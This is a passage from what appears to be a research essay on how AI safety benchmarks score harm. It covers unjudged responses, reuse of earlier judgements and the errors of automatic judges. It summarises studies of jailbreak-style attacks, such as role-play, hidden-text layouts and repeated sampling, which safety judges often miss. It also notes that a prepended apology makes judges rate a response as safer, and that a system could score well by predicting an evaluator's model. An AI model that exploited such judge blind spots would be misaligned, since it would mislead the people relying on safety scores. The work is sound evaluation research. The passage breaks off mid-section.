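1. An assessor or a language model reads the pooled documents judged relevant to a query and lists up to 20 nuggets. Each is either "vital", meaning that a good answer must contain it, or merely "okay".
2. An assessor or a language model reads each system's answer and marks every nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported.
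3. The main score is the number of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, divided by the number of vital nuggets. A system's overall score is the average across queries.

One vital nugget for a query about African rulers' role in the triangular trade was that they exchanged slaves for firearms. An answer gets credit for stating that fact in any wording.

Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scores with human-based scores for 45 runs. For 36 queries, assessors had edited nuggets drafted by a language model and then checked the answers by hand. Kendall's τ between the automatic and human-based rankings was 0.887. For another 20 queries, assessors had written the nuggets themselves, and τ was 0.727. Having fewer queries may explain part of this drop, because τ was 0.826 on a 20-query subset of the first group.

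Agreement was much weaker on individual queries, where the average τ ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 depending on the measure and nugget set. Errors that partly cancel out in a system's average can still make the verdict on a particular answer wrong. Agreement on individual queries improved when people supplied the nuggets and the language model only checked the answers.

Nuggets therefore move much of the human work from the response to the prompt. Assessors took about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for each query, but the same list can be used for every later system. A person, or an automatic judge that makes its own errors, still has to do the second step for each new response.

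*Conversational Gold* (Abbasiantaeb, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) measured those errors in a test of systems that search for information during a conversation. For 1,356 pairs of a response and a nugget, a majority vote of three crowd workers decided whether the response contained the nugget. The language model GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs. Its Cohen's κ was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A smaller language model, DeBERTa, agreed on 80.5% of the pairs, but its κ was only 0.25.

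The choice of nuggets also affects the ranking. For the same 79 turns of conversation, human assessors extracted 2,279 nuggets and GPT-4o extracted 6,680 shorter ones. Rankings by the share of nuggets covered correlated at τ = 0.731 between the two sets.

The same study provides evidence against matching by similar wording. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also scored the systems with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a response shares with a reference answer written by a person. Kendall's τ between the ROUGE rankings and the rankings by nugget coverage was between −0.18 and 0.15, so the two were almost unrelated. The run with the highest score on one version of ROUGE covered only 15% of the human nuggets, while a run with a lower score covered 40%. A better similarity measure could still work, since BEM, a trained model that compares the meaning of answers, had a τ of 0.57 to 0.69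 with nugget coverage.

Nuggets don't remove pool bias either. When assessors draw them from pooled documents, a new system gets no credit for a correct fact that appears only outside the pool. If a language model writes the nuggets instead, a competent RAG system can reproduce or approximate them, as *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out. The system could then score well by predicting what the evaluator's model would list.

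### What nuggets would miss about harm

These nugget studies measure whether an answer contains the information a user needs, and none of them scores harm. Pradeep and colleagues explicitly limit their method to measuring that information. An answer that contained every vital nugget and one dangerous piece of advice would get full marks.

A safety benchmark could reverse the method by listing, for each prompt, the facts or instructions that would make a response harmful. This might work for questions about making a particular weapon, where experts can name the critical steps. It would be harder with insults or encouragement of self-harm, because the harm may lie in the tone or the advice as a whole.

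A dangerous fact missing from the list would make a new model look safer than it is, as would counting unread responses as harmless. The evaluator would also need to decide how many listed facts make a response harmful, and whether to count a fact that the model mentions only in a warning.

### Why reuse mostly covers refusals

Refusals tend to resemble one another, since many consist of an apology, a statement that the model cannot help and perhaps an offer of something safer. Harmful responses can differ more, because two models can give different instructions, invent different false claims or write different abusive messages. A rule that reuses judgements of similar responses will therefore tend to match refusals and leave harmful responses unjudged. This argument is based on how the responses are written, and its strength will depend on the prompts, the models and the matching rule.

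Suppose a new model refuses 90 of 100 prompts and gives harmful responses to the other 10. A similarity rule matches 80 of the refusals and one of the harmful responses to responses that have already been judged. Coverage is 81%, but nine of the ten harmful responses are among the 19 that remain unjudged. The error in the harm rate depends on how the benchmark scores those 19.

The argument is weaker for models that rarely use stock refusals. Some respond to a risky question by challenging its premise or giving general safety advice, and annotators for *Do-Not-Answer* counted both as harmless. A model that does this would have lower coverage than an equally safe model that always apologises, so coverage would vary with style as well as harm.

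Harmful responses have some regularities too, especially at the start. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained five classifiers to recognise harmful responses, then showed them only the beginning of each one. On a measure that rewards finding harmful responses and penalises false alarms, the classifiers scored about 85–95% as high with the first 30% of the text as with the full response. The opening therefore often reveals whether a model is complying with a harmful request. The study didn't measure how similar refusals are to one another, but its result suggests that a trained automatic judge could recognise some harmful responses that have no close match in the pool.

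### Failures specific to one model or family

Evaluators could also ignore the wording and assume that a new model will fail on the same prompts as the pooled models. Mishra and colleagues sent the same 6,000 prompts to seven models, so their results can be used to check this assumption. The prompts included ordinary requests, direct requests for harmful help and attempts to override a model's instructions. The models came from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families and had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

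Mishra and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label each response as harmful if it complied with a malicious intent. Of the 41,944 responses with a clear label, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful. Harm rates ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model.

| Prompts on which… | Number | Share of the 509 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one model failed | 509 | 100% |
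| exactly one model failed | 159 | 31% |
| all seven models failed | 18 | 3.5% |
| all three Gemma models failed, and no other model did | 43 | 8.4% |

The assumption is partly right, because failures cluster on certain prompts. If each model had failed independently at its own rate, at least one model would have failed on about 1,370 prompts, rather than 509. This clustering is unsurprising, since about half the prompts have no malicious label. But on those 509 prompts, an average of only three of the seven models failed. So a judgement that one model's response was harmful is a reason to check the other models' responses to the same prompt, but not enough to label them.

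If the pool had left out the whole Gemma family, every Llama and Qwen response people judged for the 43 prompts would have been safe. Copying those verdicts to the Gemma models would have missed 129 harmful responses, about an eighth of all harmful Gemma responses. The full number missed would be higher, because the 43 prompts exclude those on which only one or two Gemma models failed. Including one Gemma model in the pool would have revealed a harmful response to each of the 43 prompts, although people would still have needed to judge the other two Gemma models' responses.

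Some of these failures may be less specific to one model than they look, because the study has only one response from each model to each prompt, and a model that passed might fail on another attempt. Labelling errors could have a similar effect. If the automatic judge wrongly flagged one in 500 of the safe responses, it would create about 80 false failures, many of which would appear to affect only one model. Two people checked 1,050 responses, and the judge agreed with them on 95.4% and 92.6%, but one person marked 161 responses as harmful and the other only 103. Chance and labelling errors are less likely to explain the 43 Gemma prompts, because the same pattern would have to appear in all seven responses. Mishra and colleagues attribute this kind of overlap to the training data and methods that models in a family share. They didn't test the largest commercial models, whose failures may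 overlap more or less than those of the seven models here.

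## How unjudged responses are scored

Some of a new model's responses usually remain unjudged even after a benchmark's makers reuse every old judgement they can. To calculate the model's harm rate, the makers can count these responses as safe, count them as harmful, or leave them out. This choice alone can change the model's rank.

### The error of each rule

The error depends on the model's coverage, c, its harm rate among judged responses, h, and its harm rate among unjudged responses, u. The true harm rate is a weighted average of the two:

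true rate = ch + (1 − c)u.

The makers know c and h but not u. Subtracting the true rate from the score under each rule gives that rule's error.

| Rule for unjudged responses | Score | Error (score − true rate) | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | ch | −(1 − c)u | never too high |
| Drop them | h | (1 − c)(h − u) | too low if u is above h, too high if u is below h |
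| Count them as harmful | ch + (1 − c) | (1 − c)(1 − u) | never too low |

When unjudged responses are dropped, the subtraction is h − ch − (1 − c)u. The first two terms combine to (1 − c)h, so the result is (1 − c)(h − u).

All three errors shrink as coverage rises and disappear when c reaches 1. Adding prompts doesn't reduce them if coverage and the two harm rates stay the same. If none of a new model's responses have been judged, counting them all as safe gives it a perfect score of 0%, counting them all as harmful gives it 100%, and dropping them leaves no responses from which to calculate a rate.

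### How a more harmful model can look safer

In an invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 prompts. People have judged all of model A's responses but only 600 of model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful among judged responses | 80 of 1,000 | 6 of 600 |
| Harmful among unjudged responses | none unjudged | 100 of 400 |
| True harm rate | 8% | 10.6% |
| Score with unjudged counted as safe | 8% | 0.6% |
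| Score with unjudged dropped | 8% | 1% |
| Score with unjudged counted as harmful | 8% | 40.6% |

For model B, 60% of responses were judged. Of the judged responses, 1% are harmful, compared with 25% of the unjudged ones. Counting the unjudged responses as safe makes B's score 10 percentage points too low, and dropping them makes it 9.6 points too low. Under both rules, B ranks as much safer than model A, although B is more harmful.

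Counting the unjudged responses as harmful gives the right order only by luck, because B would score 40.6% even if all 400 of them were safe and its true rate were 0.6%.

A gap this wide between h and u is possible if the makers copied labels to responses that resembled judged ones, because this method gives labels to refusals more often than to harmful responses. B is safer than A only if 0.6% + 0.4u is below 8%, which means u must be below 18.5%. We can't tell from the judged responses whether it is.

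### Why the search convention has the opposite effect

Counting unjudged responses as safe is the same calculation as counting unjudged documents as not relevant, which is the convention in search evaluation. Both undercount, but search evaluators are counting relevant documents and safety evaluators are counting unsafe responses. The convention therefore makes new search systems look worse than they are, but makes new models look safer.

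Developers of a new language model benefit when its responses go unjudged, so they have less reason to ask for more judgements than developers of a new search engine, who lose credit when its results go unjudged.

### A search test that scored harm separately

TREC's Health Misinformation track ran from 2019 to 2022 and scored helpful and harmful documents separately. In 2021, participating systems searched more than a billion English web pages for answers to questions such as whether to put ice on a burn. Incorrect pages counted as harmful rather than merely irrelevant (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*).

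Assessors recorded how useful each page was, whether it supported the treatment, and how credible it was. The organisers compared the page's position on the treatment with an answer from a credible source, then scored the page on a scale from 12 to −3. Useful, correct and highly credible pages scored highest, and pages that weren't useful scored 0. Useful but incorrect pages scored below 0, with more credible ones scoring lower, presumably because searchers are more likely to believe them.

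The organisers then made two lists for each question. One ranked the pages with positive values from most to least helpful, and the other ranked those with negative values from most to least harmful. They compared each system's results with both lists using a measure called compatibility.

### How compatibility handles unjudged pages

Compatibility measures how closely a system's results match an ideal ranking. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, calculate it with a formula called rank-biased overlap:

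RBO = (1 − p) × the sum, over depths i = 1, 2, 3, …, of pⁱ⁻¹ × (overlap at depth i) / i.

The overlap at depth i is the number of documents in the first i places of both rankings. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value represents a searcher who looks further down the list. If several documents tie in the ideal ranking, the evaluator uses the order that best fits the system's results. A good system has high compatibility with the helpful list and low compatibility with the harmful one.

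The ideal ranking leaves out both non-relevant and unjudged documents. On the harmful list, an unjudged page therefore counts as not harmful.

Suppose assessors have found two harmful pages for a question, x and y, of which y is less harmful. A pooled system returns x, then y, then only harmless pages. A new system returns an unjudged page z, then x, y and the same harmless pages. The table uses p = 0.8.

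| Depth | Weight, (1 − p)pⁱ⁻¹ | Overlap / depth, pooled system | Overlap / depth, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

The two systems have the same overlap from depth 3 onwards. Over the whole list, harmful compatibility is 0.60 for the pooled system and 0.32 for the newcomer. If z also gives dangerous advice, the newcomer has returned three harmful pages and the pooled system only two, yet the newcomer's lower score makes it look much safer.

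An unjudged page near the top can lower the helpful score in the same way, which makes the system look worse. The main measure in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues) is the helpful score minus the harmful score. The two errors partly cancel in this difference, but how much depends on what the unjudged pages contain. If most of them are harmful, the difference will still tend to make the new system look better than it is.

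### Why a low harm score needs a second number

The 2021 results show how misleading a harm score can be when read alone.

| Run | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| vera_mt5_0.5, which used the correct answers | 0.297 | 0.038 | 0.259 |
| mt5, best automatic run on the difference | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| watgoog, lowest harm score | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
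| BM25 baseline | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |

The run called watgoog had the lowest harm score of all 71 runs, but it ranked only 29th of the 41 automatic runs on the helpful score minus the harmful score. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (Zhang, Naderi and colleagues, 2022) interprets its scores as a sign that it retrieved neither helpful nor harmful information. TREC's *Health Misinformation Track results* are consistent with this, since the run scored only 0.05 on a standard measure of how well it ranked useful, correct pages.

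A system could also get two low scores because assessors hadn't read its pages. This is less likely for watgoog if its top results were in the pool, which was 20 documents deep. The two scores alone wouldn't show whether a new system's pages were useless or unread.

A safety benchmark could make the distinction clear by dividing each model's responses into three published shares. Model B's would be 0.6% judged harmful, 59.4% judged safe and 40% unjudged. It would then be much harder to mistake B's 0.6% for a result like Model A's, which is based on 1,000 judged responses.

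Some judgements were also incomplete because assessors marked a page as useful but accidentally skipped the question of whether it supported the treatment. The track organisers' scale groups these pages with neutral ones, which have positive values, so such a page goes on the helpful list even if its advice is wrong.

*University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which systems tried to retrieve every useful but incorrect document. Pooling results from such systems could give assessors a wider range of harmful pages to judge. This would help less with language models, since their new responses rarely match old ones.

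### Condensed lists, bpref and residuals

Search researchers have developed several alternatives to treating unjudged documents as not relevant. One is to score a condensed list, which leaves out the unjudged documents, so a judged document in fifth place might move up to third. The evaluator scores this shorter list as usual.

The measure bpref, short for binary preference, checks whether judged relevant documents rank above judged non-relevant ones:

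bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over the relevant documents retrieved, of (1 − n / min(R, N)).

R is the number of documents that assessors have judged relevant to the query, and N is the number they have judged non-relevant. For each relevant document, n is the number of judged non-relevant documents ranked above it, capped at R. Unjudged documents don't affect the result.

Another approach reports the uncertainty along with the score. Rank-biased precision (RBP) gives the result at rank i a weight of (1 − p)pⁱ⁻¹ and adds up the weights of the relevant results. The residual is the total weight of the unjudged results. Treating all unjudged results as non-relevant gives the lowest possible score, and adding the residual gives the highest.

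Suppose a system's first five results are relevant, unjudged, non-relevant, unjudged and relevant, and assessors have judged no other documents for the query. With p = 0.5, the five weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125, and all later results have a combined weight of 0.03125.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| RBP with unjudged documents treated as non-relevant | 0.53 |
| RBP on the condensed list | 0.63 |
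| RBP with its residual | 0.53 to 0.88 |
| bpref | 0.50 |

Each bpref value depends on a different kind of comparison from RBP, so 0.50 and 0.53 don't mean that the two methods nearly agree.

Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2015) warn in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* that condensing the list, keeping a residual and treating unjudged documents as non-relevant all have drawbacks. They consider bias unlikely when evaluators compare pooled runs using only results within the pool's depth.

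Condensed lists and bpref work best when the judged documents are representative of the unjudged ones. If the two unjudged documents in the example are non-relevant, condensing the list overstates the system's score by 0.09. A residual doesn't assume that the judged documents are representative, and it is most informative when the unjudged documents are far down the list. With p = 0.5, an unjudged document in first place adds 0.5 to the residual, while one in tenth place adds about 0.001.

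The usual convention can also be adequate if the pools are large enough, according to *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC's tests on COVID-19 research. Most measures give stable comparisons between two runs with similar, small numbers of unjudged documents. If the numbers are very different, the overview recommends using a measure that tolerates missing judgements or requiring a larger gap in scores before concluding that the runs differ.

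Similar coverage offers less protection against ranking errors on a safety benchmark when many responses are unjudged. Suppose model C also has 60% coverage, with harm rates of 2% among its judged responses and 5% among its unjudged ones. Its true harm rate is 3.2%, far below B's 10.6%. Yet C scores worse than B both when unjudged responses count as safe (1.2% versus 0.6%) and when they are left out (2% versus 1%). Both rules reverse the order because the two models have very different values of u despite having the same coverage.

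The search methods also lose some of their advantages when each model gives one response per prompt. There is no ranked list to condense and no order to measure with bpref, so using only judged responses means dropping the rest. The residual still applies, but an ordinary harm rate weights every response equally, so the residual is 1 − c, which is 40 percentage points for B.

Evaluators can instead predict the missing labels. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) tested this in search, with only one known relevant document per query. The predictions often differed from human assessors' labels, but they ranked systems much more reliably than using the single known document alone. The ranking could still be wrong if the predictions consistently favoured one system.

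### When judgements are missing at random

If evaluators chose which responses to judge at random, dropping the unjudged ones gives the right harm rate, apart from sampling error. The judged and unjudged groups should then have about the same harm rate, so h − u is close to zero.

Statisticians call a weaker condition "missing at random". Under this condition, some kinds of response can be more likely to be judged than others, as long as the evaluator knows what distinguishes them. Among responses that are alike in those respects, whether a response is judged must be unrelated to whether it is harmful.

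For example, suppose a benchmark has 500 medical prompts and 500 weapons prompts. A model's harm rate is 2% on the medical prompts and 20% on the weapons prompts, so its overall rate is 11%. Evaluators randomly choose 450 medical responses and 150 weapons responses to judge, and find about 9 and 30 harmful ones, respectively. Ignoring the unjudged responses gives a rate of 39/600, or 6.5%, because weapons responses are underrepresented among the judged ones. Calculating a rate for each category and averaging the two gives 11%. Weighting each judged response by the inverse of its chance of selection makes the same kind of correction.

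Selective review usually breaks the condition because the reason for judging a response is related to its harmfulness. Automatic filters are meant to pick out harmful responses, so the unread ones should be safer on average. Matching responses to earlier refusals picks out safe ones, so the rest should be more harmful on average. In the earlier illustration of filtering, reviewers confirmed that about 44 of the 50 flagged responses were harmful, but about 16 of the other 950 were also harmful. The table compares that case with a lottery and with model B.

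| How evaluators chose the responses | True harm rate | Score with unjudged dropped | Score with unjudged counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew 600 of 1,000 by lottery | 6% | about 6% | about 3.6% |
| Read only the 50 that a filter flagged | 6% | 88% | 4.4% |
| Copied labels to 600 responses resembling judged ones (model B) | 10.6% | 1% | 0.6% |

Excluding unjudged responses works well when the judged ones were chosen at random. When a filter chose which responses to judge, excluding the rest gives an absurd result, and counting them as safe comes much closer to the true result. Neither rule works for B.

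The judged responses alone can't show that the others are missing at random, because a model's unjudged responses could be safe or harmful without changing any existing label. To check, evaluators need to know how responses were chosen for judging, or judge some of the unjudged ones.

Leaving whole prompts unjudged can damage a ranking less than leaving only some models' responses unjudged. In the 2021 health track, assessors ran out of time and judged only 35 of the 50 questions. The organisers excluded three more because assessors had found no harmful pages for them, so every run was scored on the same 32 questions. The ranking might have been different on the missing questions, but no run gained from having more of its answers left out than another.

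### When bounds settle the order

Evaluators can avoid assumptions about u by calculating the lowest and highest possible harm rates. Setting u to 0 gives ch, and setting it to 1 gives ch + (1 − c). For B, these bounds are 0.6% and 40.6%. A's rate of 8% falls between them, so either model could have the lower harm rate.

The bounds determine the order of two models only if their ranges don't overlap. If B's judged harm rate stayed at 1%, its coverage would need to rise to about 93% before its upper bound fell below A's 8%. Models with similar harm rates need even higher coverage. In *Do-Not-Answer*, people marked 14 of ChatGPT's responses as harmful and 16 of Claude's. If three of ChatGPT's harmless responses had not been judged, its total could have been anywhere from 14 to 17, and the order of the two models would have been unknown.

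Strict safety thresholds also leave little room for unjudged responses. AILuminate's top grade allows at most 0.1% of responses to be harmful, or 12 of 12,000. If people had to confirm that grade without making assumptions about the responses they hadn't read, no more than 12 responses in total could be harmful or unjudged.

When very few labels are missing, however, the bounds can be informative. Of the 42,000 responses that Mishra and colleagues collected, 56 had no clear label. The overall harm rate is 3.65% if all 56 are counted as safe and 3.79% if all are counted as harmful. If all 56 came from a single model with 6,000 responses, that model's range would be wider, at almost one percentage point.

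These bounds cover only the missing labels. They assume the existing labels are correct and don't account for how a model might respond to other prompts.

Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming a maximum value for u, but the resulting ranking is only as reliable as that assumption. If they assumed that no more than 10% of B's unjudged responses were harmful, B's upper bound would fall to 4.6% and they would rank it safer than A. In the example, 25% of those responses are harmful, so the ranking would be wrong.

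## Automatic judges validated on a few models

Bounds often leave two models unranked, so benchmark makers usually fill the gap with an automatic judge. The procedure has five steps.

1. The makers collect responses from a few models, the pool, and people label each response harmful or harmless.
2. The makers train a classifier on some of these labels, or write instructions that tell a language model how to apply the benchmark's policy.
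3. They run the judge on labelled responses that they held back, and count how often it matches the human label.
4. If the match is close enough, they run the judge on every model's responses, including those of newcomers.
5. They rank the models by the share of responses that the judge marks harmful.

The judge labels every response, so the benchmark's makers no longer need a rule for unjudged ones. Instead, they rely on the judge making much the same errors on new models as on the pooled models. If the labels held back in step 3 come from the pooled models, a close match with the judge's labels shows only that the judge can label new responses in a familiar style.

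### When judge error changes the order

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on a model. Recall, r, is the share of the model's harmful responses that the judge marks harmful. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of its harmless responses that the judge marks harmful. If the model's true harm rate is p, then on average

measured rate = rp + f(1 − p).

If r and f are the same for two models, the difference between their measured rates is (r − f) times the difference between their true rates. As long as r is greater than f, the measured rates rank the two models correctly, even if both rates are far from the truth. But the gap shrinks, which makes close pairs harder to separate.

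If r or f varies by model, the ranking can reverse. In an invented example, models A and B each give 1,000 responses, and 60 of A's and 100 of B's are harmful.

| Judge | Marked harmful, model A | Marked harmful, model B | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 (6%) | 100 (10%) | A |
| r = 90% and f = 5% for both | 54 + 47 = 101 (10.1%) | 90 + 45 = 135 (13.5%) | A |
| Same, but r = 50% for B | 101 (10.1%) | 50 + 45 = 95 (9.5%) | B |
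| Same as the second row, but f = 10% for A | 54 + 94 = 148 (14.8%) | 135 (13.5%) | B |

Small changes in the false-alarm rate f have a large effect on the counts because most responses are harmless. Raising f from 5% to 10% adds 47 responses to A's count, while cutting r from 90% to 50% removes only 40 from B's.

Validation can easily miss the problem. If A was pooled and B is the newcomer in the third row, the makers will have found that the automatic judge judged 94.7% of A's responses correctly. It judges 90.5% of B's correctly, which also seems acceptable.

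Recall (r) and the false-alarm rate (f) can vary widely between judges. Seven judges were tested on C-SafeQA, the Chinese-language benchmark from *Who Judges the Judges?*. Four models each answered 9,415 prompts, most of them altered to get around safeguards. On the altered prompts, the judges' recall ranged from 23% to 64% and their false-alarm rate from 3% to 69%.

The next table shows the rates that two of these judges would report if each had its average error rates on all four models. The paper doesn't report these calculated rates.

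| Model | Harm rate, reference labels | Calculated rate, YuFeng-XGuard (r = 63.5%, f = 12.4%) | Calculated rate, PolyGuard (r = 43.5%, f = 68.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 11.7% | 18.4% | 65.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.7% | 19.4% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 25.1% | 62.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 30.1% | 27.8% | 61.3% |

YuFeng-XGuard misses more than a third of the harmful responses but still ranks the models correctly. PolyGuard completely reverses the ranking because it flags a smaller share of harmful responses than of harmless ones. Even a small labelled sample would reveal PolyGuard's problem, since it judged only 34% of responses correctly. Errors that vary by model are harder to find, because the benchmark's makers need labelled responses from the models concerned.

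### A judge checked on nine models

Few safety studies report a judge's errors separately for each model, but *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) does. It extends HateBench, a benchmark that tests how well hate-speech detectors recognise hateful text written by language models. Becker, Jongen and colleagues collected 16,524 responses from nine models, too many to label by hand, so they had another language model, GPT-5-mini, label each one as hate, not hate or "not applicable", meaning that the responding model had declined to answer.

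They checked the judge twice, first against the human labels that came with the original HateBench and then against their own labels for 100 randomly chosen new responses from each model. In the second check, the judge's labels differed from theirs on 112 of the 900 responses (12.4%), and the rate varied widely by model.

| Model that wrote the response | Disagreement, original labels | Disagreement, 100 new responses | Share of all new responses the judge called hate |
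|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 28.9% | 36% | 40% |
| Dolly | 16.5% | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2% | 1% | 25% |
| GPT-5-nano | not included | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | not included | 0% | 0% |

With a sample of only 100, OPT's true disagreement rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 46%, and a model with no disagreements could still have a rate of 3%. But the differences between models are much larger than this uncertainty, and OPT had the highest rate in both checks.

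The kind of disagreement matters as much as the number. All 17 of GPT-4's disagreements were refusals that the judge had labelled "not hate", so they didn't affect its count of hateful responses. Most of OPT's were harmless responses that the judge had labelled as hate, which raised its count. If at least 26 of OPT's 36 disagreements were of this kind and the rest were missed hate, the judge overstated OPT's rate by 16 percentage points or more. Correcting an error that large would put OPT's rate below GPT-3.5's and reverse their order in the table.

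GPT-5-mini made almost no errors when judging three models, all of them from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5-mini. For two of the three, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, there is a simpler explanation than favouritism: they declined to answer about 83% of the prompts, and refusals are easy to label. Becker and colleagues note that OPT and other small models sometimes write incoherent text, and that profanity in harmless responses could mislead a detector. Validating a judge on models that mostly refuse would therefore reveal little about how it handles a model like OPT.

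### Models and attacks unlike the validation data

The mismatch can be worse when testers attack the models by altering prompts or resampling responses until a model complies. Attacks can distort a model's responses, which may then look unlike anything in the judge's validation data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four published judges on responses from four models under five kinds of attack, including simply asking repeatedly. The prompts were 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests.

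People labelled 6,642 responses on a five-point scale, where a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the responses and hired annotators for the rest. A review of 90 of the hired annotators' labels found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful.

For the main comparison, the researchers chose equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack, so a coin flip would be right half the time. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%. When the attack was simply asking repeatedly, the judge released with HarmBench correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. The effect of other attacks on accuracy varied by model, so a judge that passes a check on one model and one attack may fail on another pairing.

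Adjusting the judges' thresholds wouldn't have solved the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Chance would be 50%.

Because most attempted attacks fail, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, and StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless response in the set. About 78% of the labelled responses were harmless (the paper's text attaches this percentage to the harmful ones, which contradicts its counts). The study is good evidence that judges do poorly on doubtful cases and that the difficulty varies by model. It can't give their error rate over all of a model's responses, so it doesn't show that judges are right only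 half the time in ordinary use.

The errors did change a ranking, though of attacks rather than models. One attack takes up to 10,000 samples per prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison it had the highest measured success rate, but it fell to last when the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless response in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses. A benchmark that samples each model repeatedly and counts any flagged response as a failure has the same weakness.

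C-SafeQA shows another way judge error can depend on the model. All seven judges missed most harmful responses to two types of altered prompt that hide the meaning in the layout of the text, with recall of at most 14% on one and 26% on the other. Judges were generally better at recognising harm in responses to role-play prompts. According to *Who Judges the Judges?*, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 resist role-play fairly well but are vulnerable to hidden text, while one role-play prompt succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 almost 60% of the time.

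The judges would therefore tend to miss a larger share of the harm from Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. These two models are in fact safer than Kimi-K2.5, so here the error would only exaggerate a real difference. If two models had similar harm rates, the same error could determine which one ranks as safer.

The paper breaks down judge errors by topic and type of prompt but not by model, though anyone could calculate the error rates for each model from the public records. Three language models produced the first verdicts for the reference labels, and a fourth reviewed the disagreements. Experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases and 40% to 80% of the others, so an error that all three models shared could remain in the unanimous cases that nobody checked.

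### When an apology makes a response look safer

Some of a judge's errors come from the style of the responses. Safe responses often begin with an apology, so a judge may learn to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. The judges picked the safer response in each pair or called a tie.

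In one test, the researchers paired each response with a copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. The two were otherwise identical, so the judges should have called a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Most of the other judges also favored the apologetic copy. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

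A second test was closer to how evaluators compare models. The researchers paired responses from two different models and added the apology to all the responses from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The effect was much smaller than in the first test because the paired responses had real differences, but it could still reverse the order of two similar models. Swapping which response came first had a larger effect, up to 29 points. This order effect doesn't arise when a judge reads one response at a time, as most safety benchmarks require.

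A judge's agreement with human annotators didn't predict its resistance to these effects. Larger judges generally agreed with annotators more often than smaller ones, but they weren't consistently harder to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why with a hypothetical dataset in which 80% of the safe responses include an apology. A judge could agree closely with people on that dataset by recognising either harm or apologies.

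A serious weakness of validation data pooled from a few models is that they may not show whether an automatic judge detects harmful content or just a missing apology. If those models always apologise when they refuse and never when they comply, either kind of judge would match the labels equally well. Responses from a new model that apologises and then gives harmful instructions would distinguish the two, but nobody has labelled them. The judge could rate that model as safer than it is, and could rate a model that refuses without apologising as more harmful than it is.

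### Whether several judges do better than one

Combining judges can cancel opposing errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of three models, one of which tended to favour the first response in a pair and another the second. This jury was less sensitive to apologies and response order than most individual judges, although neither effect disappeared. It also agreed with people about as well as the best single judge.

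Voting can't correct an error that the judges share. On some prompts in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. When three judges misjudged a response, the fourth was much less accurate than usual, and one judge was right only 17% of the time in such cases. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor substitute for human labels on a new model.

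The same researchers suggest keeping only the prompts that judges handle well. With the 41 easiest of the 100 prompts, average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70%. A benchmark made this way would have more reliable labels, but it would drop important subjects where harm is hardest to recognise.

### How the judge's instructions affect the ranking

The people who validate a judge also choose its instructions, which can change the ranking even if the judge and the responses stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The versions differed in whether they told the judge to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of a safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

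The judge applied all 12 versions to six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench prompts. Three of the versions gave these harm rates.

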